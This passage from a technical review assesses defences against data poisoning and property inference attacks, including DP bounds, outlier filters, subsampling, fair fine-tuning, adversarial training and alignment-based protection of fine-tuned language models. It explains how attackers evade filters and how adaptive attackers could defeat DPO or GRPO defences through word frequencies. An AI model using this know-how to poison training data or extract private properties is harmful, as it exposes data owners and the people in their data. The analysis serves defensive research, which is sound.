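But the bounds are small, and they don't grow with the training set. At $\epsilon=0.1$, the bound for a 90% reduction is 24 records whether the set contains a thousand records or a million, and 24 records are 0.0024% of the larger set. At $\epsilon=1$, the setting at which Naidu's model lost little accuracy, the bound rules out almost nothing. The version of the theorem for $\delta>0$ is weaker still, and allows for an attacker who reduces the cost to zero.

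Ma and colleagues also attacked private learners directly. Their attacker could adapt to the defence because it knew all the clean data and the distribution of the noise, though not the random values the learner would draw. On 317 artificial points with $\epsilon=0.1$, altering 10 points left an expected cost of 3.43, and altering all of them reduced it to 1.20. Noise seems to have caused much of the remaining cost, since records that led ordinary training exactly to the target still had a cost of 2.12 when the private learner trained on them.

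On real data, the attacker tried to make a model rate the worst of 1,598 red wines highly. With $\epsilon=1$, altering 100 wines, or 6.3% of the data, brought the model substantially closer to that goal. In all the experiments, the attacks achieved less than the bound allows. Ma and colleagues couldn't tell whether stronger attacks exist or the bound overstates what an attacker can do.

### Limits on records and outlier filters

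A simpler defence is to restrict what a record may contain. The owner can reject impossible values, such as a pixel brighter than white, and remove records that look unlike the rest. Both measures reduce how far one record can move the model. The pair of filters described earlier roughly halved the damage that poisoning did to the Dogfish model.

Attackers can plan for such limits. Ma and colleagues moved every altered record back into the permitted range after each step, and their attacks still worked. Koh and colleagues designed attacks to evade filters. With 3% poisoned data, they raised a spam classifier's error on the Enron emails from 3% to 24% despite several common forms of outlier detection. Attacks not designed to evade the filters failed. A filter that stops an existing attack may therefore do little against an attacker who knows about it.

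For property inference, filters that examine only the features have almost nothing to detect, because the poisoned records in SNAP describe ordinary people with one label switched. A filter that also checks labels might do better, but it would remove genuine records too. In the earlier example with 10,000 training records, the world with fewer saleswomen has about ten genuine records of saleswomen with high incomes, alongside 40 poisoned records falsely labeled as high-income. Removing every record of a high-income saleswoman would get rid of the poison, but the model would then learn that no saleswoman earns a high income. The owner would also have to suspect that the attack involved saleswomen.

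Limiting how much data each contributor may supply would cap the share that one contributor can poison. This would work best against attacks on large groups, which take about 5% poisoning unless the attacker can use a suitable subgroup. A limit of 1% wouldn't stop the attack on saleswomen, which needed 0.4%, and an attacker could get around a limit by using several accounts.

### Subsampling to a chosen proportion

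The remaining four defences are meant to stop property inference, and each was tested mainly against attackers who don't poison the training data. The most direct defence changes the proportion the attacker wants to learn. An owner with records of 700 women and 300 men can discard 400 of the women's records at random and train on equal numbers. The attacker then learns only that the training set was balanced.

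The drawback is that this owner discards 40% of the records. An owner with records on 50 women and 950 men would have to discard 90% to reach an even split.

Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, tested subsampling on language models. In the medical dialogues used for PropInfer, with chat-completion training, it raised the counting attack's average error from 3.5 to 13.9 percentage points, about the same as always answering "50%". On MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculations, subsampling lowered the model's accuracy from 37.4% to 34.9%. Accuracy was about 17% before any fine-tuning, so the model kept most of the improvement from fine-tuning. The attackers used the same methods with and without the defence.

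Subsampling may fail completely if the attacker also poisons the data. In the earlier example with 1,000 training records, the attacker's records made up 27% of all records of women when 30% of the clean records were women, and 14% when 70% were. An owner who can't tell which records are poisoned discards poisoned and clean records of women at the same rate, so these percentages don't change on average. An ideal model's predictions for women depend on the mix of labels among women, not on how many women there are, so its predictions would still differ between the two cases even though both training sets are now half female. Nobody appears to have tested this, but it follows from how the poisoning attack works.

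### Fair fine-tuning

Naidu's defence is meant to make a model treat two groups alike, so that its behaviour doesn't reveal which group it trained on. The owner first trains the model as usual, then fine-tunes it on data from the group that was missing or rare. The owner also includes some of the original data in the fine-tuning so that the model doesn't lose what it learned. The fine-tuning penalises violations of equalised odds, a fairness standard that requires a model to make each kind of error at the same rate in both groups.

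Number the groups 0 and 1, and let $r_{g,y}$ be the share of people in group $g$ with true label $y$ for whom the model predicts label 1. The violation is the larger of the two gaps between the groups:

$$\Delta_{EO}=\max\big(\,|r_{0,0}-r_{1,0}|,\;|r_{0,1}-r_{1,1}|\,\big)$$

Under Naidu's theorem, the attacker's advantage is at most $\Delta_{EO}\times W$. The weight $W$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how much the two candidate populations differ in their mix of groups. If women make up 30% of one population and 70% of the other, at each value of the true label, then $W$ is 0.4. Among people with the same true label, the share of positive predictions is the average of the women's and men's rates, weighted by group size. Raising women's share by 40 percentage points therefore changes that average by 0.4 times the gap between the two rates, which is no change if the gap is zero.

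This argument limits how differently one model treats two populations, but the attacker in the inference game has to decide which of two possible models they are looking at. Suppose training produces a model that always answers "yes" if the data is mostly male, and one that always answers "no" if it is mostly female. Both models satisfy equalised odds perfectly, so the attacker's advantage would be zero under the theorem, yet a single query reveals which model it is. The bound therefore applies only to attacks that use the difference in a model's positive predictions between the two populations. Naidu acknowledges a related limit, that the bound doesn't strictly cover the accuracy gap used in the experiments.

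In those experiments, the original models had trained on only one group. The table shows the accuracy gap between groups, in percentage points, and the model's accuracy on the group it first trained on.

| Data and groups | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, men and women | 14.3 | 2.5 | 79.6% | 75.7% |
| Income, white and non-white people | 15.3 | 3.7 | 79.7% | 71.1% |
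| Reoffending, Black and white defendants | 2.0 | 3.4 | 68.2% | 63.8% |
| Credit, men and women | 14.0 | 6.0 | 70.3% | 69.7% |

Naidu counts a gap of less than 10 points as undetectable. That threshold favours the defence, because an attacker with enough test records and a few shadow models could probably detect a gap of 3 points.

The fairness penalty also contributes less to the defence than its name suggests. On the income data for men and women, fine-tuning on both groups without the penalty reduced the gap from 14.3 to 4.2 points, and adding the penalty reduced it to 2.5. Most of the improvement therefore came from including women in the fine-tuning data. When the original training data contained at least 10% of each sex, the gap was never more than 1.6 points, even without the defence. The simple attack can detect that a group is missing, but it can't measure ordinary proportions, so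 these tests show little about stronger attacks that can.

The attacker in these tests didn't adapt, and Naidu didn't try the shadow-model attacks that work best. Equalised odds might help against poisoning, since mislabelled records of women raise the model's rate of positive predictions for women, and the penalty would push that rate back towards the rate for men. This would require clean data for fine-tuning, and the owner would have to know which trait to protect. A poisoning attacker can choose any trait, even a column of coin flips.

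### Training a model against a simulated attacker

Yang and colleagues designed their defence for companies that sell access to their models. The owner simulates an attacker and changes the model's parameters until that attacker can no longer infer a chosen property. At each round, the owner looks for parameters that maximise

$$\text{attacker's error}\;-\;\lambda\times\text{model's loss on its own task}$$

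where $\lambda$ here sets how much the owner values accuracy. Earlier defences of this kind used a fixed attacker. Yang and colleagues let the simulated attacker respond after every change by giving more weight to the shadow models that most resemble the altered model. The owner then changes the parameters again, and the two sides take turns until the model settles.

This would normally require hundreds of shadow models. To save time, the defence trains 100 and estimates the parameters of 400 more, using a formula that predicts how a model's parameters respond to small changes in its data. Mei and Zhu used a very similar formula for steering.

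The test used the Bank Marketing records from Portugal. The owner wanted to hide whether more than 5% of the customers had defaulted on a loan. An attacker who could see the model's parameters guessed correctly 55% of the time, and one who could only query it was right 52% of the time. When the defence did not simulate a responsive attacker, these figures were 60% and 61%. With 100 trials, differences of around 5 percentage points could be due to chance, so the benefit of simulating a responsive attacker is uncertain. The protected models predicted customers' decisions with about 90% accuracy.

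The accuracy figure is also less impressive than it looks, because about 88% of the customers in this dataset turned down the bank's offer. A model that always predicts refusal would be nearly as accurate.

This is the only defence against property inference described here whose designers made adaptation by the attacker central to the test. However, the attacker adapted only by reweighting shadow models that had gone through ordinary training. A better-informed attacker could apply the whole defence to each shadow model and learn what protected models look like. Yang and colleagues prove that the exchange between owner and attacker converges, but this doesn't prove that other attacks would fail against the final model.

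A defence that makes the model uninformative on average could also fail against poisoning, because it could leave predictions largely unchanged for the group whose labels the attacker switched. Someone who had poisoned the data would query that group, whereas the attacker in the tests with query access used 1,000 randomly chosen records.

### Alignment training for language models

Huang and colleagues protect a fine-tuned language model by changing what it writes. They use alignment training, which developers already use to make models prefer some responses to others, for example to avoid harmful content. The owner picks a public proportion, such as 50% women, and trains the model until its output matches. This doesn't require the original training data.

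The experiments tested two standard methods. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the owner generates pairs of texts in which one patient is a woman and the other a man. If the model writes as a woman too rarely, training makes the woman's text more likely relative to the man's. Otherwise, it does the reverse. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model generates a batch of texts and receives a reward for each one from the under-represented group. The owner measures the proportion again at every step and stops training when it is within a few percentage points of the goal.

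The table gives average results, in percentage points, for the medical dialogues after chat-completion training. The true shares of women were 30%, 50% and 70%, so always answering "50%" would give an average error of 13.3 points.

| Defence | Counting attack's error | Word-frequency attack's error | Output's distance from 50% women |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 | 14.3 |
| Subsampling | 13.9 | 13.4 | 3.0 |
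| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 | 3.5 |

Simple counting failed against both methods, but the attack that uses word frequencies still did much better than always answering "50%". Alignment changes how often the model writes as a woman, but it doesn't directly change which words the model uses when writing as one.

DPO probably still reveals something to a careful attacker, even though its error of 17.4 points makes it look like the best protection. If the output is 4.3 points from 50% on average, the error can't be more than about 17.7 points, and it only gets that high if nearly every deviation is in the wrong direction. So models trained on 30% women must have written as women slightly more than half the time, and models trained on 70% slightly less than half. An attacker who knew about the defence could reverse the estimate. The word frequencies support this interpretation.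 On a fresh set of prompts, undefended models used the word "his" less as the true share of women rose, while models defended with DPO used it more.

Huang and colleagues' main test of an attacker who changes tactics used four prompts that hadn't been part of the alignment training, including role-play. The counting attack's error was 4.2 points without a defence, 7.6 with GRPO and 11.7 with DPO, so the protection weakened but didn't disappear. The frequency of the word "her" still tracked the true share of women almost as closely as before, with a correlation above 0.9 after either method. An attacker who put their own shadow models through the same alignment training could look for signals like this one, but the shadow models in the experiments appear to have received only the fine-tuning.

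The evidence that alignment preserves the model's usefulness is mixed. On the medical dialogues, the quality score was about 0.84 with or without the defence, but the model had scored 0.85 before any fine-tuning. That measure could hardly show a loss, because fine-tuning hadn't produced a gain. MedCalc-Bench is a better test of usefulness, and accuracy there was 37.4% without a defence, 36.8% with DPO and 37.0% with GRPO. But the counting attack was barely effective on that data even without a defence. Its error was 1.0 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for always giving the same answer.

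Protecting several traits at once was harder. Huang and colleagues set a goal of 5% each for digestive disorders (true share 12.7%) and mental disorders (true share 5.1%). After alignment, the share of digestive disorders in the output was still about 3 to 4 points from the goal. For mental disorders, the output moved closer to the true share than it had been without the defence, because the goal was almost the same as the true share. This isn't necessarily a leak, since an attacker who knows that the owner chose the number in advance has no reason to believe it is the true share.
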